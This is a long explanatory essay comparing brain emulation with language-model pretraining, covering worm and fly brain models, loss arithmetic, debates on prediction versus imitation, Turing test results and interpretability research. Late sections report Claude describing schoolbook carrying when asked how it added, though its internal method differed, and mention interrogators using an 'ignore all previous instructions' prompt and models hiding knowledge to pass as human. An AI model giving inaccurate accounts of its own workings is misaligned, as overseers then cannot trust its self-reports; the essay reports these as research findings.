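Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that any successful signal processor, evolved or engineered, must keep its signals largely separate from its other physical details. Such a system has to maintain a certain relation between its inputs and outputs. It has vastly more physical details than signals, such as the position of every molecule, and it would fail if those details could easily disturb the signals. Because of this separation, someone copying the system needs to reproduce only the signals and what each part does to them. The weather lacks this separation because it doesn't have to maintain any such relation between inputs and outputs.

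As evidence, Hanson cited the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears, which reproduce an ear's function well enough without simulating its physics. He added that people can still do most jobs after a knock on the head or while taking moderate doses of drugs that interfere with the brain's signaling chemicals.

This is a good answer to the claim that only human-designed systems have details a copier can ignore. It gives a reason to expect that a simplified description of the brain exists, but it doesn't identify the signals, and Hanson admitted that nobody knew how many there were. The evidence from drugs is also limited, because a drugged brain still has all its machinery, whereas a copier who wrongly dismisses a slow chemical process leaves it out altogether. For example, a copy without the process that strengthens connections between neurons might hold a sensible conversation but be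 unable to remember it afterward.

In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee accused Hanson of changing his claim. On the podcast, Hanson had said that nobody needed to know how the brain worked to copy it. Now he said that somebody had to find its key signals, which Lee argued already meant understanding it in some detail. Lee added that nobody had made an artificial ear by scanning a natural one. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electricity, so they built a device that did the ear's job differently. They couldn't do that for the brain because nobody knows its job in comparable detail.

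Lee was right about the ear. It is an example of replacing an organ by understanding its function, and emulation is supposed to work without that understanding.

Lee's other example was protein folding. Biologists knew the sequence of many proteins and the chemistry of their parts but couldn't compute the shapes they fold into. He doubted that even the most powerful computers would manage this for an arbitrary protein "within our lifetimes". But in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. It did this by learning from known structures, not by simulating the folding atom by atom, so Lee was still right that people can know all the parts of a system and be unable to compute the whole from them.

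Hanson then added a note to his post saying that replacing human workers requires no understanding of the brain beyond decent models of each cell type as a signal processor, and that good models of some cell types already existed. This version is clearer and more consistent with his original claim, since it requires understanding cells but not thought. But the artificial ear no longer counts as evidence, because nobody built it from models of ear cells. Experiments could then test whether cell models and a scan are enough.

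The physicist Richard Jones later gave a reason to doubt it, which Hanson quotes in *Reply to Jones on Ems*. Thinking changes the brain's connections by changing individual molecules, so Jones regarded the molecule as the basic unit to copy. Hanson answered that some chips can also be rewired while in use, and that the same reasoning would rule out artificial replacements for other organs, even though those replacements work without molecular models. The chips show that a computer can reproduce rewiring if someone knows the rule for it, but someone still has to find the rule for brains.

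### Porcelain and mainframes

Cognitive scientists often describe their work as reverse engineering the mind. *Modern Alchemy* (Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, 2025) argues that this phrase confuses two incompatible activities, and that neither can succeed with something nobody engineered.

The first case is porcelain, which Chinese potters were making in its familiar form by the Yuan dynasty (1279–1368). Europeans bought enormous quantities and tried to imitate it with glass, soapstone and animal bones. Florence produced a softer version around 1575, and the alchemist Johann Böttger made true porcelain in Saxony in 1708. Europe's potters were also helped by the spying of a Jesuit missionary, who described the Chinese method in letters home in 1712 and 1722.

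Guest and colleagues define copying a substance as finding ingredients and a method that together produce something with all the relevant properties of the original. Fifty candidate ingredients allow 2^50 selections, or about 10^15, without counting the choices of quantity and temperature. But checking the result is fairly easy, because each matching property, such as whiteness or translucency, adds to the evidence.

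Copying a computer means building a machine that runs every program the original runs and gives the same output for every input. The insides can be completely different, as they often were in the Ryad computers. The first Ryad machines appeared within a few years of the decision to copy IBM. Checking such a copy is hard, and a theorem from 1953 shows that no general procedure can decide whether two computers are equivalent in this sense.

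Guest and colleagues object that scientists who call the mind a computer often test their models as one might test a copy of porcelain, by measuring how well the model's activity correlates with a brain's. Similar activity is a poor guide to whether two machines do the same job, because two identical laptops can show unrelated pictures, and a laptop can play the same film as a much smaller computer with different hardware. They add that the people who copied porcelain and IBM's computers could take information from the makers, while scientists studying the mind have no maker to take it from.

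This is persuasive as a criticism of treating a correlation as an explanation, and the experiments on the 6502 led to much the same warning. It is less persuasive as an argument against copying a brain, because matching a system's parts, connections and current state is still one way to match its behavior. The identical laptops show different pictures because their states or inputs differ. The team that copied the 6502 was not being inconsistent when it matched the chip's structure, as if the chip were a substance, and then checked its function by running games.

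The theorem applies equally to Ryad and Bun, so it isn't a special obstacle for brains. The contrast between centuries and years doesn't reveal much about minds, because Ryad's engineers had IBM's manuals, while European potters worked for most of that time without instructions. Porcelain also gives Hanson's view some support, since Böttger succeeded decades before modern chemistry could explain what happened in his kiln. Of the argument's parts, only Lee's point that nobody can look up which properties of a brain have to match applies to emulation.

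### Forty years with a worm's wiring diagram

The best test case should be *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimeter long with some 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand through printed microscope images. The diagram combined data from several worms and showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to copy the worm going back to the 1990s. None reproduces everything the worm does, which suggests that the wiring is not the main difficulty.

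OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but the worm can't find food by smell or learn. The developers had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that control a cell's voltage, so they filled the gaps with data from other species. BAAIWorm, from 2024, models 136 neurons in detail and simulates how the brain and body affect each other. Its worm zigzags toward an attractive chemical. But its developers could check their cell models against recordings from only five representative neurons. Nobody had measured the strengths of most connections between neurons, so the developers used software to adjust them until the simulated activity resembled recordings from real worms.

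A 2023 experiment helps explain the slow progress. Researchers stimulated individual neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often spread differently than one would expect from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they aren't connected to. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides, a large group of such chemicals. In Hanson's terms, these chemicals carry some of the signals, so a copy of the wiring alone would omit them. A more detailed scan might capture them, and Hanson says most people who think emulation is possible expect to need one.

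The worm may also be a harder case than its size suggests. Many of its neurons send smoothly varying signals, whereas most animals' neurons fire distinct pulses, and it depends unusually heavily on signals outside the wiring. The work has also been scattered among small groups. Forty years of attempts have shown that a wiring diagram isn't enough to copy the worm's brain, but nobody has yet tried with complete data on the cells.

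### A fly brain made of identical neurons

A fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons, yet a much cruder model of its brain has made some surprisingly good predictions. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, which gradually leak away, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how little else there is to it. Every neuron has the same threshold and timing, and the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

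w_ij = c × A_ij,

where A_ij is the number of synapses between them, with a minus sign if neuron j inhibits other cells. The constant c is the same for the whole brain, and the researchers set it by trial and error.

The researchers then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons. The model predicted which other neurons would respond and which ones a fly needs to extend its proboscis, the tube it eats through. It also predicted that the pathways for sugar and water partly overlap, which experiments on real flies confirmed. When they activated the model neurons that sense touch on the antennae, the model identified the small circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae.

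Hanson had asked for a decent model of each cell type, but the fly model uses the same one for all of them. Its success suggests that for some simple reflexes, a copier can ignore most of what distinguishes one neuron from another. But the fly is a favorable case. Mineault notes that its wiring varies little between individuals and largely determines what its circuits do, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. The predictions were also limited to which neurons fire when someone activates a particular sense. The model had no body, and its connections never changed, so it could not predict what a fly would do after learning that a smell meant danger.

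In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a version of this model to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* quotes Eon as saying the original model predicted motor behavior with 95 percent accuracy. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) gives 91 percent for the version with a body and adds that this version cannot form memories. Neither figure means that the copy reproduces nine-tenths of a fly's behavior. Judging the demonstration also requires knowing how much of the walking came from the copied wiring and how much from the software that turns neural signals into leg movements.

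This became a practical problem in September, when the research center Janelia, Google and their partners released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. The map, presented in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), has about 166,000 neurons and includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which the brain uses to control the body. Within days, people posted videos of fly brains playing the video games *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. Mineault examined the projects with available code and found that most did not show a fly brain turning sensation into action. The *Beat Saber* fly had been trained on one song, made little use of what it saw, and couldn't play other songs. Some projects had trained a flexible program on top of the wiring, which could have learned the game by itself. One way to check would be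 to shuffle the connections and train again, because if the fly still played, its wiring wasn't responsible.

Mineault's conclusion was that nobody had uploaded a fly.

### How far away is a human brain?

Researchers have become much better at mapping brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm map and roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Computing power is less of an obstacle than Lee expected. A single graphics processor can simulate an insect's whole nervous system, and large clusters have run simplified models approaching the size of a human brain.

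The main shortage is data on what the cells do. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once, even at speeds too slow to catch individual pulses. The closest attempts cover about 80 percent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons. Activity has to be recorded in a living brain, which can't sit under a microscope for years as a dead one can, and Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will record every neuron in a mammal's brain in the foreseeable future. They propose learning from small animals how a cell's structure and molecules determine its behavior, then using that knowledge to fill in the models of larger brains. This knowledge amounts to Hanson's cell models, which are still largely missing.

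*State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that emulating a brain with under a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A mammal's brain would cost far more. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse's brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the traced neurons. Better software has since reduced the need for correction. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's.

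The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) reports estimates of three to eight years to simulate a full fly or zebrafish brain and a few decades for a human one. Some of the scientists who made these forecasts are also seeking money for the work, so they may be optimistic. A deeper difficulty is that, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, it is still unknown which biological details a faithful copy needs. Forecasters can track progress in scanning and computing, as Sandberg and Bostrom hoped, but they cannot extrapolate when those details will be known.

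### Learning a brain from recordings

Not modeling the cells at all might avoid that question. Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, proposes recording an animal's brain activity and behavior for a long time and training a neural network to predict both from what came before. The recordings could be of single neurons or whole regions, and finer recordings should give better predictions. Mitelut calls the result an emulator, though by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition it would be a simulation unless it also reproduced the brain's inner workings. Mitelut conjectures that with enough data the network would behave just as the animal does and might even be conscious, although nobody had explained how the brain produces behavior or consciousness.

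Mitelut calculates that collecting such data is feasible. Recording from 128 places in the brains of 15 rodents, 1,000 times a second for two years, would yield about 120 trillion measurements, comparable to the estimated amount of text used to train GPT-4. But measurements taken a thousandth of a second apart add little new information. And if the rodents were mice, which have 70 million neurons each, each recording site would have to cover half a million neurons.

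The proposal also relies on the fact that surgeons can make patients see images or feel an urge to move by electrically stimulating the brain. Mitelut takes this as a sign that experiences and actions don't depend on one exact chain of causes. However, the surgeon is stimulating an intact brain, which turns the stimulation into an image or an urge, and a network trained on recordings would have to do that processing itself.

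Early results from simpler versions are modest. Zanichelli and colleagues describe networks trained on recordings from 284 worms, which could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, if the networks kept improving at the same rate. Another network was trained on two hours of recordings from most of one zebrafish's brain. In a situation absent from its training data, it predicted the next moment better than later ones, and extra training on two other fish didn't help. Neither project tried to predict behavior.

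These networks at least had data from inside the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate what is lost without such data by imagining a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A true emulation would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

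## Is training a model to predict human text a form of copying?

Developers train language models on text from many millions of people, but the training data contains only what those people wrote. Working through the arithmetic that guides training helps explain in what sense the network copies them.

### The number that training reduces

For each token in a document, the training software takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to it in advance. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. A token assigned a probability of 50 percent scores 1 bit, one assigned 25 percent scores 2 bits, and one assigned 0.1 percent scores about 10 bits. Researchers call the average over all tokens the loss, and training gradually reduces it.

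Suppose people who write "She put the milk back in the" continue with "fridge" 70 percent of the time and "refrigerator" the other 30 percent, and that each word is one token. A model that gives them 60 and 40 percent has an average loss of

−0.7 log₂ 0.6 − 0.3 log₂ 0.4 = 0.912 bits.

If people write "fridge" 70 percent of the time and "refrigerator" 30 percent, a model that predicts those probabilities has an average loss of 0.881 bits, the lowest possible. An overconfident model that gives "fridge" 99 percent also ranks it first, but its average loss is 2.003 bits because it loses 6.6 bits each time the word is "refrigerator."

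In general, if p(x) is how often people continue with token x and q(x) is the model's probability for it, the average loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

The first part is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows p exactly. The second is the divergence of q from p, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. In the example, the entropy is 0.881 bits and the divergence is 0.031 bits. Training can reduce only the divergence, so the loss is lowest when the model's spread of continuations matches people's. Turing applied the same standard when he suggested matching the differential analyser's spread of answers for π.

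Developers can't measure the two parts separately. Most long passages occur only once, with a single continuation, so nobody sees the 70/30 split. Developers measure the loss on text they kept out of training, since a network could get a very low loss on its training text by memorizing it. This shows which of two models is closer to p, but not how far either is from it.

### From one token to a whole document

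To generate text, software picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so a model that matched the probabilities of human text perfectly at every step would also produce each document as often as people do.

Real models match people only approximately. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) examines whether a small loss still guarantees realistic passages. It considers a test that reads some human text followed by k more tokens and tries to detect whether the model wrote those tokens. If the test flags the model's continuations more often than people's, by a margin of α, then making the flagged continuations less likely would reduce the model's loss by at least α²/4k per token. So if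 even a slightly larger network can't get a noticeably lower loss, no test up to a certain size can tell the model's passages from people's by more than a small margin.

The formula also suggests why tiny reductions in loss can matter. If a test flags 100-token passages by the model 10 percentage points more often than passages of the same length by people, removing that difference might reduce the loss by as little as 0.00004 bits per token.

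The theorem applies to recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind most current language models, and it assumes that training finds the best network of a given size. The computing time in its guarantee grows at least exponentially with the length of the passage. The guarantee is also an average over text that people write, so a model could satisfy it and still respond badly to an unusual prompt.

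Although each token gets its own score, training also adjusts a network's processing to help it predict later tokens. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that this happens because a transformer reuses its earlier processing when it predicts those tokens. Even predicting a single move in a written record of a chess game can require working out the player's plan.

### Matching outputs by any method

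The loss depends on the network's probabilities, not on how it computes them, so two networks that always give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one works much as a person does and the other in a completely different way. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) shows that anything in the preceding text that doesn't change the next token's probabilities is irrelevant to the loss. For example, if each word in an artificial language depended only on the word before it, a network could discard everything earlier and still reach the minimum loss.

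Pretraining is therefore output-only copying. The table compares it with the engineering cases.

| Case | What the copier could examine | Specification | How people checked the copy | What somebody had to understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traced chip | Every layer, in photographs | None needed | Tests on finished chips | How to trace, etch and manufacture a chip |
| Ryad mainframes | IBM's manuals and some of its machines | The manuals | Running IBM's software | How to design a computer that follows the manuals |
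| Super Nintendo emulator | A working console and its games | Partial | Comparison with a real console | What each instruction and chip does |
| Bun port | All the source code | None beyond the code itself | More than a million automated checks | Both programming languages |
| Intel's Copy Exactly | The original production line and its staff | Recipes that couldn't cover every detail | Measurements at four levels, from gas flows to finished chips | How to run and measure the process |
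| Brain emulation (proposed) | A scan and limited recordings | None | Comparison with the animal or person | What each type of cell does |
| Pretraining | Text that people wrote | None | Loss on unseen text, then tests of ability | How to train a network |

The engineers who pretrain a model understand the loss, the network's design, how to select text, and how to keep training stable. They don't need to know why a chemist who wrote some of that text chose one word over another, or how the finished network will predict that word. They need to know less about what they are copying than an emulator's author does, because the training procedure finds a way to reproduce the behavior.

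The check is also weaker. Near could run a new test program on a Super Nintendo to see the right answer, but a developer can't ask the people who wrote the training text how they would continue a new passage, and can only use the continuations they already wrote.

### A copy of many writers at once

A Super Nintendo emulator copies one kind of machine, but a pretrained model has to predict text by many kinds of writers, including novelists, lawyers and customers writing complaints. The 70/30 split might not describe any of them. If half the writers say "fridge" 95 percent of the time and the other half say it 45 percent of the time, the average is 70 percent. A model that can't tell the groups apart can do no better than an average loss of 0.881 bits on this word choice, while one that can tell from the earlier text which group the writer belongs to can reach 0.640 bits. If people in the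 first group also tend to write "colour", the model can reduce its loss by learning that the two words go together.

*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats every document as if someone had first drawn a hidden context and then chosen words to suit it. If a story is set in a bar, a character is more likely to order a drink than a three-course meal, even if the bar was mentioned many sentences ago. The more the text reveals about the writer and the situation, the narrower the range of people the model has to consider.

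But narrowing the range is not the same as copying an individual. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), the best model matched a named author's style in about a third of its reviews, and the others almost never did. In a quote in the blog post *speaking with ghosts*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes language models as "imperfect replicas" that distill humanity's documents. That seems about right, as long as it means that the models replicate documents rather than the individuals who wrote them.

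### What the writers left out

A document is only a partial record of what its writer was doing. To illustrate this, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in 2020 imagined an octopus that listens in on an undersea cable between two people. The octopus learns which messages tend to follow which, but it never sees the things the people are talking about, so Bender and Koller argued that it couldn't learn what the messages mean.

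Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, turn part of this worry into mathematics. Let M be what a speaker means, U the words they use, and C the context. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after reading the words is

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even for someone who was there, which is usually small. The second is the ambiguity that only the context can resolve. Suppose a builder shouts "Slab!" half the time to ask for one and half the time to warn that one is falling. Someone who reads only that word can't be right about its meaning more than half the time, even after reading a trillion more words from other building sites. Cheng and Cotterell prove that the limit applies to any system that works from the words alone, even a perfect learner with unlimited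 data.

Language models partly avoid this obstacle because they normally read the earlier conversation, which Cheng and Cotterell count as part of the context. If the transcript mentions a crane and a loose chain, a warning becomes more likely. The limit is strict only for things that nobody wrote down, such as where the builder was pointing.

The limit also applies to recovering meanings, not to predicting words. When the text lacks the information needed to predict a word, the resulting uncertainty is part of the entropy, which no model can reduce. A model could therefore reach the lowest possible loss without recovering what the builder meant.

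### Do language models only imitate people?

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), thinks that language models merely mimic people. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview (*Richard Sutton*, 2025) that the models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel objected that predicting trillions of tokens of text requires building a model of the world.

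Sutton is right that pretraining compares the network's predictions with what somebody wrote and never with the results of the network's own actions. But his distinction between what people say and what happens is not so sharp, because a lot of text records events. The record of a chess game, a weather log and the results section of a scientific paper all contain things the writer didn't choose. To predict them well, a network has to learn something about chess, weather or chemistry as well as about writers.

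Sutton added that language models make no real predictions because nothing changes in them when they turn out to be wrong. After training, developers do usually leave the network's weights fixed. But during pretraining, as Patel pointed out, a surprising token produces a large loss, and the software adjusts the network in response.

They also disagreed about whether imitation is a sensible start. Patel suggested that a model trained on human text could go on to learn from rewards, and noted that such models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different from learning about the physical world, and that AI systems built on human knowledge had always lost in the end to systems that learned for themselves. He even denied that animals have any basic learning process called imitation. When Patel cited Henrich's work on traditions,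 Sutton accepted that people learn from their elders but called it a small addition to trial and error. Learning from elders may add little for squirrels, but it seems odd to play it down when the question is how to learn what humans know.

### Is predicting a person harder than being one?

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues against the belief that a model trained on human text can't become more intelligent than the people who wrote it. (GPTs are OpenAI's family of language models.) A writer can choose the prime numbers 43 and 47, multiply them, and write that the prime factors of 2,021 are 43 and 47. A model reading from left to right sees 2,021 first, so it has to find the factors to predict the rest. If the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply them easily, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor the product in a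 reasonable time. Cao and Vempala use the same kind of sentence as an example of text that models can't predict once the numbers get large enough.

Human errors are another example, since people make them without effort, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires knowing that person very well. Yudkowsky concluded that being a person isn't enough to do the model's task. He added that because the task is different from being a person, it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as people do.

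The loss formula doesn't refer to how well a person would predict, which supports the claim that there is no ceiling at human ability. People are also bad at this task. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) tested people and models on the same collection of web pages. People did worse than GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, both in how often their first guess was right and in how good their probabilities were. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that the models may have won because they had stored more general knowledge, and that a good predictor may still be a poor planner. But the participants could presumably write much better than GPT-2-large, so predicting what a person will write is a different skill from writing like one.

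Another of Yudkowsky's examples is less convincing. He imagines someone making up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo" and a mind so powerful that it gives "mongo" a 20 percent chance in advance. In the example of the primes, the model only has to calculate an answer that the text determines, but the text may not determine a made-up word. If it doesn't, the uncertainty is part of the entropy, and a more intelligent predictor would do no better. Yudkowsky's imaginary mind can also read the speaker's entire social media history, but even that may be little help in predicting "mongo".

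One published reply agreed that performance on the training task isn't capped at human level but called parts of the argument confused. According to this reply, brains also learn partly by predicting sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting text perfectly. Physicists at a particle collider, for example, are in a sense predicting what they will see on their instruments. Brains are too limited to become perfect predictors, and networks are limited too, so the lowest conceivable loss is a poor guide to what a particular network will learn. Similarly, some people try to predict lottery numbers, but we can't judge their intelligence by the difficulty of that task.

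The reply also gave a reason why a network might end up with some human ways of thinking. If people regularly make a certain arithmetic mistake, the most efficient way to predict it may be to carry out the same faulty steps. Random mistakes are not worth predicting individually. The same training could lead to methods like ours or to very different ones, depending on the network's design and limits. Yudkowsky answered that he had been comparing the task with human ability, not with everything a brain could in principle be trying to do. That clears up much of the dispute about difficulty, but it doesn't support his claim that human-like thinking would be surprising. To support that claim, he would need to show that human methods are hard for a network to learn or inefficient for it to use.

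Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted that a language model is best thought of as a predictor but asked where its useful thinking comes from. A model might work out how a news story will end to predict what a journalist will write. Or it might predict, step by step, what a person would think about the story, and reach a good conclusion because those steps are good. Christiano proposed asking the model for the outcome directly and then for a person's reasoning about it. If the second approach does better, the model is getting some of its ability from copying human steps. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* reviews research that offers some support for this. According to that research, some multi-step problems are impossible to learn from questions and answers alone but become learnable when the training text includes the intermediate steps.

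To show why the difficulty of a task can mislead, Christiano also invented a version of rock paper scissors in which one player sees the other's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a network that wins a third of its games has done no better than chance. How far the network has reduced its loss, and what it had to learn to do so, matter more than how hard the task would be to do perfectly.

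### One network, many characters

In 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, a researcher writing under the name janus proposed instead that a pretrained model is a simulator. On this view, the model relates to the people in its text as the laws of physics relate to the things they govern. It can continue a story about a detective and a murderer with opposite aims without sharing either aim. Janus thought that judging a model's ability by one character's answer was a mistake, like treating a student's failed exam as evidence of a limit in the laws of physics. Some users found, for example, that a model gave a better answer when they asked it to write as a much smarter version of itself.

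Janus argued that a simulator is neither an agent with its own goals nor an oracle that tries to tell the truth, since realistic text includes many statements by people who are wrong. It also isn't a copy of a single demonstrator, and it can write convincing lines for people who don't appear in its training text.

The loss is good evidence for the claim about many characters. A model that matched the training text perfectly would have to produce all the kinds of people who appear in it, and the example of the two groups shows why it helps to work out which kind is writing. The idea that the network models a scene in detail and moves it forward moment by moment has less support, because a network could get the right probabilities in some other way. Zack M. Davis, defending janus on the Alignment Forum, accepts that language models are predictors, that they probably don't work by running such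 a simulation, and that a word other than "simulator" might have been better. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, though, "simulator" suits a copy that matches only outputs.

The comparison with physics is imperfect because physical laws hold in every situation, whereas training brings a model close to people's behavior only on text like its training data. Generated text can drift away from that data. For example, if a model commenting on a chess game writes that a player has lost the queen when it is still on the board, the model then has to continue from a mistake that chess books rarely contain.

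### How a system was trained and what it became

Yudkowsky titled his argument *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, but a reviewer in a later discussion objected that it shows only that GPTs are trained to predict. Scott Alexander develops this distinction in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), a response to people who dismiss language models as "just" predicting the next token. Evolution favored people who survived and had children, but someone solving a math problem isn't thinking about having children. Similarly, a network trained to predict tokens needn't contain anything that resembles guessing which word usually comes next.

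Alexander's best evidence comes from researchers at Anthropic who studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will end. They found that the network represents the number of characters so far as a position on a twisting curve in a six-dimensional space, and effectively rotates the curve to compare that number with others. Alexander tentatively suggests that a single value would be too imprecise and a separate signal for every possible count would be wasteful. No engineer designed this method, and the researchers had to discover it in the finished network even though Anthropic had trained it.

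This fits a loss that depends only on outputs. But the loss isn't evidence for Alexander's other conclusion, that at a higher level the network's processing probably looks like ordinary thinking with a model of the world. The fact that a network was trained to predict is as bad a reason to say that it thinks as to deny it. To settle the question, researchers have to look inside the network or test it in ways that distinguish one method from another. Alexander also supports the comparison with people with predictive coding, a theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its sensory input. He calls this a close but inexact analogy to pretraining, and the theory doesn't show that two systems that learn by prediction end up with similar methods.

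The reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay also complained that the debate was losing practical importance by 2024, because developers were also training models on human ratings and on text written by other models. The debate still matters for pretraining, which supplies most of what the later stages build on. But post-training changes the goal of training and makes the assistant, one of the model's many characters, the one users normally meet.

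## Where do language models match people, fall short of them and go beyond them?

A post-trained assistant usually acknowledges that it is a machine, but it can play a person if someone describes the role. How convincing it is depends heavily on the description.

### Passing for a person

In 1950, Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

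The researchers told some of the models to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, a character they chose after trying five prompts on seven models. With this prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed for the human in 73 percent of its games and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56 percent. When the prompt only asked them to convince the interrogator and gave some background facts, they passed in 36 and 38 percent. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, passed in 23 percent, far enough below half to show that interrogators could spot a bad imitation.

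GPT-4.5 won 73 percent of its Turing test games, which makes it a less accurate copy of a person than a model that wins 50 percent. A perfect copy would win half its games because interrogators couldn't tell it from a real person. Interrogators took GPT-4.5's manner for human more often than the real person's, so reversing all their choices would have identified the real human 73 percent of the time.

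Most interrogators made the test fairly easy for the models. In 61 percent of games they made small talk, and in half they asked about things like opinions and feelings. They were most accurate when they said something strange or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried this. Lack of knowledge was also one of the better signs that a witness was human, so a model has to hide much of what it knows to pass.

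*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in Finland, where the researchers expected the less widely spoken language and the local culture to make imitation harder for the machine. Judges reached the right verdict in 17 of 36 games and the wrong one in 16, and were undecided in the other three. With so few games, the true gap between right and wrong verdicts could be as large as 30 percentage points in either direction.

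### Predicting what people choose

A model can also imitate people by predicting their decisions. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) turned 160 psychology experiments into text transcripts containing more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. A participant might, for example, choose repeatedly between two slot machines and see what each one paid. The researchers then trained a version of Llama 3.1 further on these transcripts, scoring only its predictions of the participants' choices.

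They tested the resulting model, Centaur, on participants they had left out of training. Its average loss was 0.44, using natural logarithms, against 0.56 for the models psychologists had designed for particular experiments and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. This means Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, while the others gave it 57 and 56 percent. Centaur also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task or tried a kind of task that was missing from its training. As with the loss on text, these figures don't show how close Centaur is to a perfect copy.

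Binz and colleagues regard Centaur as a step toward a unified theory of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls this a category error. It argues that Centaur is a step toward a unified model of behavior rather than cognition, because the model contains no proposed mechanisms, and that the same method could fit data that didn't come from humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also challenges the idea that a model that reproduces people's choices is likely to share their mental processes.

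The critics are right about that inference, because Centaur copies only people's outputs. Binz and colleagues do have one piece of evidence from inside the network. After the extra training, its activity predicted human brain recordings better, although it had never been trained on any. But researchers also found impressive correlations in the 6502 that did little to explain how the chip worked. Centaur seems more useful as a benchmark for psychological theories. If it predicts a choice that a theory gets wrong, the choice was predictable and the theory is missing something.

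### The same sum by another route

In 2025 Anthropic researchers showed how different a model's method can be from a person's, even on a problem as simple as 36 + 59. They built a stand-in for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku that was easier to interpret, made of features, which are components that each respond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 6. They traced which features influenced which others, then checked their account by suppressing features in the real model and seeing how its output changed.

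Claude added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the answer, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other used only the last digits and calculated that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

When someone asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and add the tens. The researchers saw a different process inside the model.

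Nobody could have discovered this by checking Claude's sums. Both methods give 95, and both get every other sum right if they work properly, so someone could test all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100 and still not know which method Claude uses. Mistakes don't necessarily reveal the method either. A child who forgets to carry gets 85, but so might a network whose rough estimate of the total is a little low.

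Asking Claude to explain how it adds did not reveal its method, because the explanation is just another output and the training loss does not require it to match the method. People who write about addition describe carrying, so a network trained on their text learns to describe carrying too. It learns to add from text in which getting the sum right helps to predict the next token. Citations are one example, because the year of publication follows from a journal's volume number and the year it started, and Anthropic found the same "6 plus 9" feature at work there.

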